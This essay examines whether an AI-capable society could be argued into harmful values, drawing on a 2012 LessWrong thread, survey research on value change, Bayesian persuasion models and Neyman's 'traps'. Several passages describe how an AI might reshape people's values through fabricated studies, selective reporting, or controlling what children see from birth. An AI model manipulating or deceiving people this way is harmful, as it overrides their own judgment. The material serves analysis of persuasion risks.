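# Could a society able to build strong AI still be argued into harmful values?

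## The question and the debate it came from

People's values change, partly through persuasion. Writers on AI and the long-term future ask how far persuasion could go in a society more advanced than any so far, and in particular whether a society able to build strong AI could still be argued into harmful values. Strong AI, an older name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Such a society would know a great deal and would have argued about ethics for a long time, but it might also face strong AI that is more persuasive than any human orator.

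In this question, values are what a person or a society ultimately cares about. Someone who comes to believe that a tax will destroy jobs has changed a factual belief, and if they then turn against the tax, they have also changed a policy opinion. Their values have changed only if they have also started or stopped caring whether other people have work.

The question took this form in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. A user named Alerus asked readers to imagine an AI whose only goal is to maximize people's subjective well-being, which includes more than pleasure and depends on what each person cares about. The AI can work out what each person cares about at least as well as the most perceptive human could. It cannot directly alter people's brains to change what they want, so it can influence their values only by the means humans already use on one another. The question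 was whether such an AI would be safe.

The handicap was meant to get past a stock objection at which discussions of this kind tended to stop, that an AI told to satisfy people would find it easier to change them, and would rewire everyone to want something easy to provide. Alerus wanted to know whether an AI placed in the society of 2012 would behave badly at once, or only after inventing brain technology that did not yet exist.

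Let W(x, v) be the well-being of people who hold values v in a world x, and let R be the set of values that the AI can bring people to hold, starting from their present ones. The AI looks for the world x and the values v in R that maximize W. If R contains only people's present values, the AI can raise W only by improving the world. If R contains every possible set of values, the AI gains little by improving the world, because almost any world is splendid by the standards of some v. Rewiring makes R enormous. The thought experiment excludes rewiring, and the question is how large R remains without it.

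Readers found other gaps in the set-up. Alerus had foreseen one, that the AI might plug everyone into virtual reality, and answered that most people would hate to lose their autonomy by force, so their well-being would fall. Another reader pointed out that the AI might create new people who are easy to please, which would change what the population as a whole wants without changing anyone's mind. A third objected that if an AI can model well-being properly, most of the problem of making AI safe has already been solved. These are fair points about the AI, but they do little to settle how far a society can be persuaded.

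The AI's goal also restrains it, because mass outrage reduces well-being and this AI would avoid any campaign that provoked it. Alerus relied heavily on this argument. But the restraint applies only to this imagined AI. A government, a religious movement or an AI with another goal might tolerate a lot of outrage, and the more general question is what persuasion can do, whoever uses it.

Alerus claimed that nobody could convince a society with the technology for strong AI to adopt ruinous values, because the values it had by then would be the ones that had worked. The opposing claim was that a good enough persuader can bring people to value almost anything, and that better technology makes this worse.

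### What counts as persuasion

The disagreement was partly about terminology. Suppose the AI finds that people's wish for human company is hard to satisfy because other people are busy and often far away, while machine companions are very easy to provide. It would do better by its own measure if people stopped caring whether their companions were human. It could bring that about in four ways, each more invasive than the last.

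- **Open argument.** The AI publishes its real reasons for thinking machine friendship just as good, along with the evidence, and replies to anyone who disagrees.
- **Deception.** It invents studies in which people with machine friends live longer, or buries the studies that found the opposite.
- **Control of surroundings from birth.** It brings up a generation among machine companions and chooses every story and lesson the children meet, so that a preference for human company hardly forms.
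- **Direct rewiring.** It alters the brain, or edits the code of a digital mind, and the longing for human company is gone.

Persuasion here means changing minds through what people see and hear, without altering the brain directly. It includes open argument, deception and control of people's surroundings.

Alerus would have objected to including control from birth, and in the thread treated controlling everything a person perceives as separate from persuasion. The opponents used "persuasion" broadly because, they argued, people's surroundings have shaped every opinion they hold. The broad definition follows the opponents' usage without accepting their conclusion. It also makes it easy to mistake evidence about one kind of influence for evidence about another. Even if adults mostly resist bad arguments, children who never hear any other kind might not. And nearly every culture raises its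 children in its own ways, but that is weak evidence that an argument could win over adults from a different culture.

Rewiring is hard to separate sharply from other influence because all learning changes the brain. A literal ban on changing brains would rule out conversation. One commenter noted that a broad ban would leave the AI unable to act at all, while a narrow one would barely limit it. A workable line separates influence that arrives through the senses, which a person can at least in principle question or ignore, from influence that bypasses them. Control from birth sits close to that line because small children can question very little.

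Value drift is a change in values that nobody chose and no good argument caused. For example, rising wealth and better medicine probably change what people care about without anyone arguing for the change.

### What "stable" could mean

Someone who calls an advanced society's values stable could mean three very different things: that its values don't change, that it can tell good arguments from bad ones, or that it corrects its own mistakes.

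An immovable society keeps its values whatever anyone tells it. It rejects good arguments along with bad ones, so any moral blind spot it has is permanent. A discerning society rejects harmful arguments and accepts good ones, so its values change only for the better. A self-correcting society sometimes accepts a harmful argument but later reverses the change.

These need different evidence. A single successful conversion refutes immovability. Discernment is harder to check, because somebody has to judge which of the winning arguments were good, and the judge's own values came from the arguments that won. For self-correction, the question is mostly how long it takes and how much damage is done in the meantime. Alerus pointed to the defeat of Nazism as a sign that humanity resists destructive values. That case supports self-correction at most, because a great many people did adopt those values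 and it took a world war to remove the regime that promoted them. Another commenter replied that once weapons exist that can destroy the world, a short lapse may be enough for catastrophe.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether strong AI would let institutions preserve their goals for millions of years, defines stability more exactly. An institution or other feature of the world is very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. The probability is what an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. A thing can also be stable against some influences but not others. For example, an institution's values might change only when certain people decide to change them.

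That last idea leads to the same paper's proposal that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This comes close to a design for a discerning society, but the institution controls how new values enter, and a harmful argument can still win a vote. How discerning the society was would depend on how well its voting or reflection sorted good arguments from bad.

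A stable endpoint is a state of a society's values that the society is very unlikely to leave once it gets there. An immovable society is already at one, and a discerning society might reach one after a long time, once it had heard all the good arguments.

### Ruinous values and values a society can live with

Harmful values are values that the society would reject on careful reflection. Some are ruinous, meaning they wreck the society that holds them, while others leave it running well.

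Alerus's claim was about harmful values that ruin a society. The commenters mostly answered with examples of harmful values that don't, such as those of a society that enjoys torturing animals, one that permits infanticide, or one that keeps the gender roles of the 1950s forever. Any of these societies could have good hospitals and fast computers. One commenter also asked why running a complex society should be a condition at all. If everybody came to prefer life as hunter-gatherers, an AI that counts only well-being would have no reason to object.

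This matters to the argument more than the thread seems to have noticed. If societies keep values because the values work, then they drop values that fail, but nothing in that process removes a cruelty that doesn't weaken the society. So Alerus could be right about values that would ruin a society, while the commenters could be right about harmful values that wouldn't.

Careful reflection is also an awkward test, because a society that someone has talked into cruelty may reflect on it from its new values and approve. The test is useful only if the persuader doesn't influence the reflection, either by choosing the premises or by controlling what people read while they think. Even then, people who start from different values may reflect carefully and reach different conclusions, in which case what counts as harmful will vary between societies.

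### Strong AI, technological maturity and lock-in

A society able to build strong AI could still lack most other advanced technologies. Technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology remains to be invented, is a later stage and may come long after strong AI.

The gap between the two conditions matters because new technologies unsettle values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of agriculture, which brought people together in larger groups, favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Similarly, the printing press helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity such shocks stop, because there are no new inventions to cause them. But in a society that has only just built strong AI, machines that think much faster than people could speed up invention and social upheaval so much that people would live through a great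 deal of turmoil in a single year. The 2012 claim is about a society at this stage, which may be its least settled, so reasons for expecting calm at maturity do not support it.

Values might also stop changing. Value lock-in is an event after which powerful actors all hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* applies the term to cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

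The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in, in the book *The Precipice*, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The newer definition avoids the word "impossible" because whether change is possible depends on who might make it, which is unclear when some of the actors are machines built to dislike certain changes. One drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that the newer definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same category as a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to. Lock-in in this sense can be good or bad, but it removes the prospect of self-correction, so a harmful value that people would have dropped after fifty years becomes far more serious if lock-in comes in year forty.

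In December 2026, the world looks close to strong AI but nowhere near technological maturity. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of strong AI by 2028 at 65%, up from 50%, according to Inc. Russia. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In September, Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not yet shown robust human-level ability across the full range of real life.

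The 2012 claim is now partly testable. Alerus and the commenters had to guess what a society on the edge of strong AI would be like, but researchers can now measure how AI persuaders affect people living in one. They cannot yet observe persuaders much better than today's, or how a society's values change over centuries.

### Four answers

The debate has produced four main answers, some of which are compatible. For instance, a society might be open to harmful persuasion for a while and then make permanent whatever values it held at the time.

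- **It resists.** The values of such a society have lasted because they work, and its people would see a ruinous replacement for what it was and fight it.
- **It stays vulnerable.** People remain open to persuasion however advanced their tools, and the same tools are available to whoever wants to persuade them.
- **It can fix its values.** Strong AI would make it feasible to preserve a society's values for millions of years, and the methods would work for bad values as well as for good ones.
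- **Continued argument would improve its values.** If people go on deliberating for long enough and in good enough conditions, better arguments tend to win, and people who began far apart may come to agree.

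## The view that such a society could not be talked into ruinous values

Alerus arrived at this claim while arguing about moral history. A commenter had pointed out how much attitudes to violence have changed since the Middle Ages, when people set fire to cats for entertainment, to see how long they took to die. The commenter concluded that people's values depend on their culture and upbringing. Alerus replied that most such changes happened because the newer values work better in a complex society.

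Put together from several comments, the case has four premises.

1. Values that help a complex society succeed outlast values that don't. Oppression and violence damage a society from within, so societies tend to become more tolerant and less violent.
2. A society able to build strong AI is already highly developed, so it already holds values of the successful kind.
3. Ruinous values would provoke outrage and resistance, as Nazism did, and an AI that wants people to be happy would not be willing to cause that.
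4. People would have advanced technology too, and would use it to improve themselves and to guard against manipulation.

The conclusion is about whole societies, and Alerus accepted that an AI might win over some people. But he denied that people can be brought to believe any claim regardless of its merits. When another commenter said a strong AI could convince a person of anything, Alerus replied in *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values* that being intelligent doesn't mean being able to do everything, and that the claim needed an argument. That was a fair demand, but the claim that a society would resist persuasion needs an argument just as much.

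### If the persuader does not mind outrage

The premise about resistance combines two claims, that people would fight back and that the prospect of a fight would deter the AI. Only the second depends on what the AI wants, but the argument relies mostly on it, because resisters don't have to win to deter an AI that cares about their happiness.

Alerus relied on this when a commenter objected that the Nazis lost because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States were stronger, not because Nazi values were destructive. Alerus conceded that the Nazis could have beaten a weaker alliance, but argued that even a Nazi victory would have come after countless deaths and left a great many people deeply unhappy, which an AI that maximizes well-being would count as a failure.

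If the persuader doesn't care, the resisters do have to win, and the premise becomes a prediction about who is stronger. The Second World War is one case, and not a very close parallel. Another commenter suggested that most of the world would probably not have intervened if Germany had done the same things to its own minorities without going to war. If so, much of the resistance was to conquest, and a persuader who invades nobody would face less of it.

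Relying on outrage at all is also a problem, because people who have come round to a new value are not outraged by it. Resistance has to come from those the persuader has failed to reach or convince. Whatever effect Nazi propaganda had on Germans, the armies that ended the regime came from countries it had not won over. A strong AI could talk to everyone at once, so there might be no one it had failed to reach.

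Even an AI that does care might decide that the outrage was worth it. Suppose that replacing people's values costs c units of well-being a year during T years of outrage, and afterwards yields an extra g units a year because the new values are easier to satisfy. Over N years, the change pays if

g(N − T) > cT.

If outrage lowers well-being by 50 units a year for 30 years and the change later raises it by only 2 units a year, the change is still a net gain for an AI that looks more than 780 years ahead. Alerus didn't specify how far ahead the AI would look. Outrage may also fade. One commenter said that the Japanese are rather fond of America, which occupied their country after World War II. Alerus argued that an AI would have reason not to force new values on people, because it could not be confident of success and the risk of a destructive war would greatly lower expected well-being. This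 is a good objection to an open campaign, but a much weaker one to a slow change that few people notice.

The premise about technology doesn't depend on the AI's goal, so it still holds if the persuader is indifferent. Alerus introduced it to answer the suggestion that an AI might control everything people see and hear. Alerus argued that by the time anyone could do that, people would have extremely intelligent security systems, so the AI could hardly take over unnoticed. This assumes that defences improve about as fast as attacks. It also addresses only hidden control, since a system that detects fake images is not much help against an argument that people have chosen to listen to.

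So Alerus's view holds against an indifferent persuader only if the defenders are strong enough or the society's values are too well rooted for argument to shift. No society has had to defend its values against a persuader much better than any human, so the survival of those values to date is weak evidence that they would withstand one. However, research on why some values take root and last supports the premise about successful values better than the forum thread did.

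### Values and energy

The boldest version of this view comes from the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. In 1982, on a dig in the Greek farming village of Assiros, Morris saw an old man ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris attributes both the man's answer and the students' surprise to how their societies obtained energy.

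Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering wild plants, tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas tend to value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris applies this scheme to the last twenty thousand years. He limits it to attitudes about equality, hierarchy and violence, but suspects that other values would show similar patterns.

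The mechanism is competition between groups. Connor Pitetti (2017), in the review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, gives the example of farming, which needs a large workforce and a complex division of labour. A farming community that accepts rank and discourages violence between its members is more likely to survive than one that doesn't, so nearly all farming communities end up accepting rank, without anyone having to win an argument for it. If this is right, Alerus has a strong point, because a persuader who preached equality to farmers would have been arguing against their whole way of life.

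The theory is very coarse, and its critics doubt that it fits the societies it describes. The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four respondents in the book, argues that classical Athens was a farming society that doesn't fit the theory's model of one, and is too important an exception to treat as a detail. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the right amount of simplification depends on the problem.

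Pitetti is not satisfied with that, and disputes Morris's reading of an anecdote he offers as support. As a graduate student in Kenya, Morris did not want to employ local people as servants, but he couldn't manage alone and hired women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this to show that a farming society had obliged him to accept farming values. Pitetti answers that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, and that Morris had depended on the labour of poorer countries all along, but in Kenya he could see it. If Pitetti is right, one source of energy can support quite different attitudes in different places. An energy source might then rule out some values without determining which of the others people hold.

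Morris's own forecast poses a different problem for Alerus. Morris expects the values people now hold dearest to stop being helpful fairly soon, and expects people to then abandon them for those of a fourth, post-fossil-fuel stage. On this theory, successful values last only as long as the conditions in which they succeeded.

### Values and wealth

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel link values to economic development. They used data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which people in 81 societies with 85% of the world's population answered the same questions between 1981 and 2001. They found that answers about family, work, religion, politics and sex varied together along two main dimensions.

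One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies at the traditional end emphasize religion, national pride, deference to authority and the ties between parents and children, and they reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Societies at the secular-rational end have the opposite preferences.

The other runs from survival to self-expression values. Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first, have little trust in other people, and tend to be intolerant of groups such as foreigners and gay people. Societies at the self-expression end put more weight on tolerance, trust, participation and quality of life.

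A society tends to become more secular-rational as its workers move from farms into industry, and to shift towards self-expression as they move from industry into services. Inglehart and Welzel argue that this happens because people who grow up taking survival for granted are freer to care about other things. Differences between age groups fit this explanation. In rich post-industrial countries, the young hold much more secular and self-expressive values than the old, while in poor countries that had seen little growth for fifty years, young and old held similar values. Generations also did not become more traditional as they aged, so the gap is not simply an effect of ageing.

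In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) also estimated how much of the difference between countries they could explain with economic factors, such as income per head, and how much with cultural heritage, such as a Protestant, Islamic or Confucian past.

| Dimension | Economic factors alone | Cultural heritage alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
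| Survival to self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

Rich countries also tend to share certain heritages, so the two effects overlap and the columns can't be added together. But heritage adds only 3 percentage points to what the economy explains about self-expression, compared with 43 points for secular values. Tolerance and self-expression seem to depend heavily on the economy, while attitudes to religion and authority seem to depend on it less.

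Countries' relative positions on these values are also stable. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, found that these positions barely changed from one round of surveys to the next, with correlations of 0.95 for self-expression values and 0.92 for secular-rational values. That makes them about as steady as countries' relative incomes, and much steadier than a president's popularity, which can change a great deal in a week.

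A country can keep its place in the ranking while its values change a lot. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest. Australians' average rating of divorce, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose from 0.45 to 0.74. Over the same decades, the share of Pakistanis who valued obedience rose from 32% to 49%, and their average rating of divorce rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

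The contrast is part of a wider pattern. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 values that Jackson and Medvedev tracked, and the variation among national views on homosexuality more than doubled. Average views in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more tolerant, while those in Asia and Africa changed little. If successful values simply spread at the expense of the rest, countries should be growing more alike. Alerus could reply that different values succeed in different conditions, and there is some support for that, because countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period. But geography has also come to matter more, as countries in the same region have become more alike in their values.

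Welzel has come closest to testing whether some values help a society succeed. *Cultures and Persons* reports that he compared changes in wealth across 49 countries with changes in emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. A rise in either predicted a rise in the other, as we would expect if Alerus's first premise were true. However, Welzel had to estimate some of the early scores by projecting later trends backwards.

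Inglehart and Welzel's explanation nevertheless differs from Alerus's. In their account, people change what they value when they feel secure, whether or not the new values help their society outcompete others. The change can therefore be reversed, and Inglehart and Welzel report that economic collapse did reverse it in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet states in the 1990s.

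This makes Nazism a much less comforting example. Germany was one of the most industrialized countries when the Nazis came to power. A persuader with ruinous values may not need an especially good argument if an economic crisis has already made people receptive. Alerus could fairly answer that a society with strong AI would be far richer than Germany was in 1930. But this account depends on whether people feel secure, and they may not during the upheaval that strong AI could bring.

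### Harmful values that work

Alerus challenged the commenters to name ruinous values that an AI could persuade people to adopt and that would make people easier to satisfy, then replied to their examples.

The value that came closest to ruinous was a return to hunter-gatherer life. Alerus answered that it can't sustain a large, complex society, that people wouldn't want it, and that a society capable of building strong AI would be very hard to convince.

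Alerus partly conceded the case of a society that tortures animals for fun. Alerus thought that people object to killing animals out of an innate compassion for life, and that this value might be easier to manipulate than others, but that it had nothing to do with doomsday.

One commenter thought there were decent arguments for allowing infanticide. Alerus gave only a general reply to this example, saying that none of the examples was a set of doomsday values and that nobody had shown why an AI would prefer people to hold them.

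Alerus's fullest answer was about the gender roles of the 1950s. Alerus said people abandoned them because women disliked them and because a society that holds women back loses what they could contribute. But women's dislike of these roles is itself a value that a persuader might try to change, especially in girls. And the loss of women's contributions matters only while the economy needs them.

Alerus's answers mostly meet the challenge. But at most they show that such a society could not be argued into ruinous values, which leaves open whether it could be argued into harmful values that it would survive.

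For some ten thousand years, most people in farming societies accepted hierarchy and thought it right for men to rank above women. Most people today would call those values harmful, but according to Morris, farmers held them because the values worked. Powerful and prosperous states also had slavery before abolition.

Animal cruelty is also a real example. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people are likely to converge on what is good, point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals. People disagree about how bad this is, but it has not stopped rich countries from functioning. They also suggest that some wrongs are harder to correct because the victims can't fight back. Oppressed groups of people have won better treatment partly by protesting,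 striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of that, and people might design digital minds that never complain. Alerus's point that women disliked the roles of the 1950s helps explain why those roles changed, but that explanation doesn't apply to victims who can't object.

In much of ordinary life, technology probably widens the range of values, including bad ones, that a society can live with. A medieval village that came to despise farm work would have starved, but a society whose machines grow the food could despise it for centuries. Even a return to hunting and gathering looks less absurd if machines keep the hospitals running. Weapons are an exception because they make a taste for conquest more dangerous.

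### Why modern values agree, and whether that will last

Alerus's argument also depends on an advanced society holding its values because they work. Many countries have come to accept democracy, more equality for women and that slavery is wrong, though views on divorce and homosexuality have diverged. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three explanations for this agreement other than the values having been proved right, and Alerus's premise is close to only one of them.

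One explanation is that the agreement is an accident of history. There was a single big wave of liberal values, and a different wave could easily have come instead. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. In that case, an advanced society's values reflect who happened to win, and there is little reason to think they are hard to replace just because the society is advanced.

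Another argument is that modern values are a product of the modern economy. Perhaps post-industrial societies favour liberal and egalitarian views because societies that hold them do better economically. This is almost the same as Alerus's own premise.

The remaining explanation is pressure to conform. Countries that trade with each other and want to avoid war have reasons to adopt similar values, or at least to profess them, and outward conformity can eventually become real belief. The Mormon Church had treated polygamy as a defining religious practice, and the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation that Mormons should give it up, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If much of today's agreement arose this way, values can change a lot without better arguments or a better-functioning society, and a powerful enough persuader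 could apply the same pressure in another direction.

The survey evidence favours the economic explanation, at least for tolerance and self-expression, because income accounts for so much of the difference between countries. The lasting influence of religious heritage fits better with historical accident, and the growing resemblance between neighbours could reflect pressure to conform. All three have probably played a part. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against reading too much into the trend. History has by definition moved towards modern values, and people who grew up with those values will naturally see this as an improvement.

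The economic explanation gives Alerus's claim its best support, but it is also the explanation that strong AI threatens most directly. If liberal values lasted because they made societies more productive, that happened in economies that ran on human work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there is no reason to expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value. The answer about gender roles is an example, because a society that confines women to the home loses very little output when machines do nearly all the work.

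Inglehart and Welzel argue that knowledge economies need highly educated workers, who get used to thinking for themselves, and that governments lose more and more by repressing such people. A government that could have machines do its thinking would lose much less by repressing them. But they also argue that security encourages tolerance and self-expression, and people can be secure even if their labour isn't valuable. If the wealth that AI produces reaches most people, they might feel safer than any earlier generation and stay tolerant. They would, however, have less bargaining power against whoever controlled that wealth and could withdraw it.

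## The view that such a society stays open to harmful persuasion

The commenters who disagreed with Alerus in 2012 pointed to how much people's outlooks already differ. One observed that humans had changed human values with results as far apart as Nazism and Jainism, an Indian religion that forbids violence towards any living thing. Another argued that genes and environment produced every human, and that people have achieved a great deal by controlling the environment alone. They have trained torturers and won converts who were willing to kill and die for a religion, while knowing very little about how the brain works. An AI that understood exactly how experience shapes the brain, and controlled everything that happened to a person from birth, could presumably do much more. The commenter thought it cautious to assume that such an AI could produce any mind we would recognize as human, and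 many that we wouldn't.

Alerus did not consider it persuasion to control everything people perceive. Alerus also insisted that people think for themselves, since otherwise no one would have formed any opinions to pass on. The commenter replied that people can only think about what reaches their senses, which the AI could control.

Most Jains grew up in Jain families, so Jainism is poor evidence about whether adults can be persuaded to adopt new values. Nazism is better evidence, because the Germans who voted for Hitler in 1932 had grown up before the Nazis ran the country's schools, although the Depression probably accounts for some of their support. Neither example shows that people can be brought to hold every possible outlook. Known cultures differ enormously, but there may be outlooks that no upbringing can produce.

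The difference between children and adults also matters less over long periods. A society replaces nearly all its members within a century, so a persuader who influenced how each new generation grew up would need to convert few adults. Parents would have to allow this, but they might agree if an AI tutor taught their children better than any school.

### How far someone can lead a perfect reasoner

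The boldest claim in the thread was that reasoning well does not protect against harmful persuasion. The commenter argued that if you controlled all the information that even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence ever received, you could lead it to any conclusion you wished. A Bayesian reasoner gives each claim a probability and revises it using Bayes's law as evidence comes in. The commenter excepted claims that the reasoner considers absolutely certain or impossible, because no evidence can change those probabilities.

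*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a persuader can gain by controlling what a rational listener learns. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows what he chose and why.

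If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that guilt is 50% likely, and convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

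The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right about the 70 innocent people. With the investigation, she is still right about 70 people, the 30 guilty she convicts and the 40 innocent she acquits. Her mistakes change from freeing 30 guilty people to punishing 30 innocent ones. This is a problem for Alerus, who expected people to be on guard against manipulation, because the judge is fully on guard and it doesn't help her.

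But her beliefs still average out to the 30% she started with. She ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. This holds for any investigation whose design she knows, because if she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should have been more suspicious already.

This puts a ceiling on what the persuader can do. If a listener thinks a claim has probability p, and will act on it only once its probability reaches some higher level t, then

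chance of success ≤ p / t.

For the judge, that is 30/50, or 60%. If she demanded 90% certainty, the prosecutor could win at most a third of his cases, and the share of innocent defendants she convicts would fall from 43% to about 5%. A persuader trying to move a listener from 1% to 99% confidence would succeed about one time in a hundred at best. Spreading the evidence over many messages doesn't help, because the same ceiling applies to the whole series. So nobody can lead a perfect reasoner to whatever conclusion they like if the reasoner knows how they choose the information it gets.

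The commenter's claim therefore depends on a listener who does not allow for selective reporting. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the listener thinks the odds are a million to one that it is fair. An AI keeps tossing the coin and reports only the heads. A listener who believes the AI is reporting every toss will double the odds on a two-headed coin with each report. After twenty heads, this listener will think the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after thirty, will wrongly put the odds at about a thousand to one that the coin is two-headed. A listener who knows the AI leaves out the tails learns nothing from the thirty heads, because a fair coin would also have produced them sooner or later.

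Formal models of persuasion usually assume a well-informed listener. Little's (2023) overview considers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy, which real people often don't. Even a perfect reasoner can allow for selection only as far as it suspects it. If it starts out thinking that a deceiver is extremely unlikely, and there is one, it can go badly wrong without making a mistake in its reasoning. So the commenter may be right about a child who grows up inside a controlled world and has no reason to doubt it. A society that has built AI persuaders and expects people to use them is in a better position than the child, though probably no better than the judge's.

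The model also covers only beliefs about facts. The judge wants just verdicts throughout, and the prosecutor changes only the judge's opinion about who is guilty. Kamenica (2019) defines this kind of persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and distinguishes it from using payments or threats to change which actions people prefer. None of the three changes what a person ultimately cares about.

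The model might still apply to people who think moral questions have answers they don't yet know, because they can treat an argument as evidence about the answer. The judge can weigh her evidence because she knows that the investigation incriminates three out of every seven innocent defendants. To weigh moral arguments the same way, people would need to know how often wrong moral views have convincing arguments for them, and nobody knows that.

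### Traps

Another argument for vulnerability concerns values directly and doesn't assume that anyone reasons well. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI safe, made it in a January 2024 memo, *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*. A memetic threat is an idea that does harm by spreading from mind to mind. Neyman imagines that humanity has built a superintelligence that does what people want, and can now settle other star systems. Neyman agrees with those who say that people should keep reflecting at that point, to avoid permanently committing to a future they would later regret, but thinks there is a substantial chance that the reflection itself would end in catastrophe.

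The argument compares the values people adopt with those they would have reached through a perfect process of reflection. A process is perfect in this sense if an outside observer, looking back on it, would say that nothing had gone wrong. Neyman gives four definitions.

- A value system is **good** for a person if it is at least half as good as the one that perfect reflection would have led them to.
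- It is **bad** for them if it is at most 1% as good.
- It is **viral** for them if merely considering it makes them more than 50% likely to adopt it permanently.
- It is a **trap** for them if it is both viral and bad.

Considering an idea, in this sense, means taking it seriously enough that a viral idea would have a large chance of taking hold.

Neyman then sets two goals. The first is to explore thoroughly enough that most people consider at least one good value system within a billion years. The second is to avoid traps well enough that fewer than half of the people who consider a good value system also consider a trap.

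These definitions are strict. A value system that resulted in losing 90% of the future's potential value would not count as bad. An idea that permanently won over 30% of the people who considered it would not count as viral, though Neyman says that such weaker ideas could also do a great deal of damage. A trap also needn't be ruinous, since people might live comfortably with one forever and never find out what they had missed.

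Neyman gives three reasons to think that viral value systems exist. One is that it is easy to imagine a value system whose followers must never consider any other. At present people don't obey their values well enough to avoid forbidden ideas, but Neyman expects mind-control technology to make such value systems a bigger danger. Using that technology to alter brains would be direct rewiring rather than persuasion. A milder version, in which believers ask an AI to hide every rival idea from them, would count as persuasion.

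The second reason is the success of Christianity and Islam, which have billions of followers. Neyman accepts that unequal power contributed, as when missionaries arrived with much better technology than the people they hoped to convert, but attributes a significant part of their success to the appeal of their ideas. The third reason is that a superintelligent AI could deliberately search for viral ideas, for instance by presenting new ones to simulated people and seeing which they adopted.

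Neyman expects better ideas to spread somewhat more easily, partly because it is generally easier to convince people of true things than of false ones. But this link is probably too weak to make most viral value systems good, and it might even reverse among the most viral, so ideas that spread widely could still do harm. Neyman puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects otherwise, and judges the record of history's most viral ideas to be okay but not great. This seems fair, since people have many reasons besides an idea's being right to take it up and pass it on.

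### The duty to listen

Exploring values thoroughly conflicts with avoiding harmful persuasion. To explore thoroughly, people need something like a duty to listen, which would require them to consider any proposed value system that might be much better than their own. Without such a duty, they would probably settle on their final values too early. But people are persuaded by harmful viral ideas through considering them, so they would have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without considering either. Neyman suggests some possible remedies, such as having AI screen arguments before people hear them, but describes the problem as really hard.

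Some made-up figures show how the difficulty grows. Suppose that people meet value systems in random order, that 1 in 1,000 of them is good, that 1 in 2,000 is a trap, and that the rest are neither. Good ones are then twice as common as traps, so the first value system of either kind that a person meets will be good two times in three:

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/2,000) = 2/3.

One person in three would meet a trap first. Those who met a good value system first would still be at risk, because they would still have a duty to listen to other ideas. With the same illustrative figures, the risk grows as follows.

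| Value systems considered | Chance of having met a good one | Chance of having met a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 75% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

A society that stopped after considering about 1,000 value systems would meet both of Neyman's goals, and one that continued to 5,000 would fail to avoid traps. If traps were ten times rarer, it could consider ten times as many value systems. But the society wouldn't know its own figures, so it wouldn't know when to stop, and over a billion years it could consider far more than 5,000.

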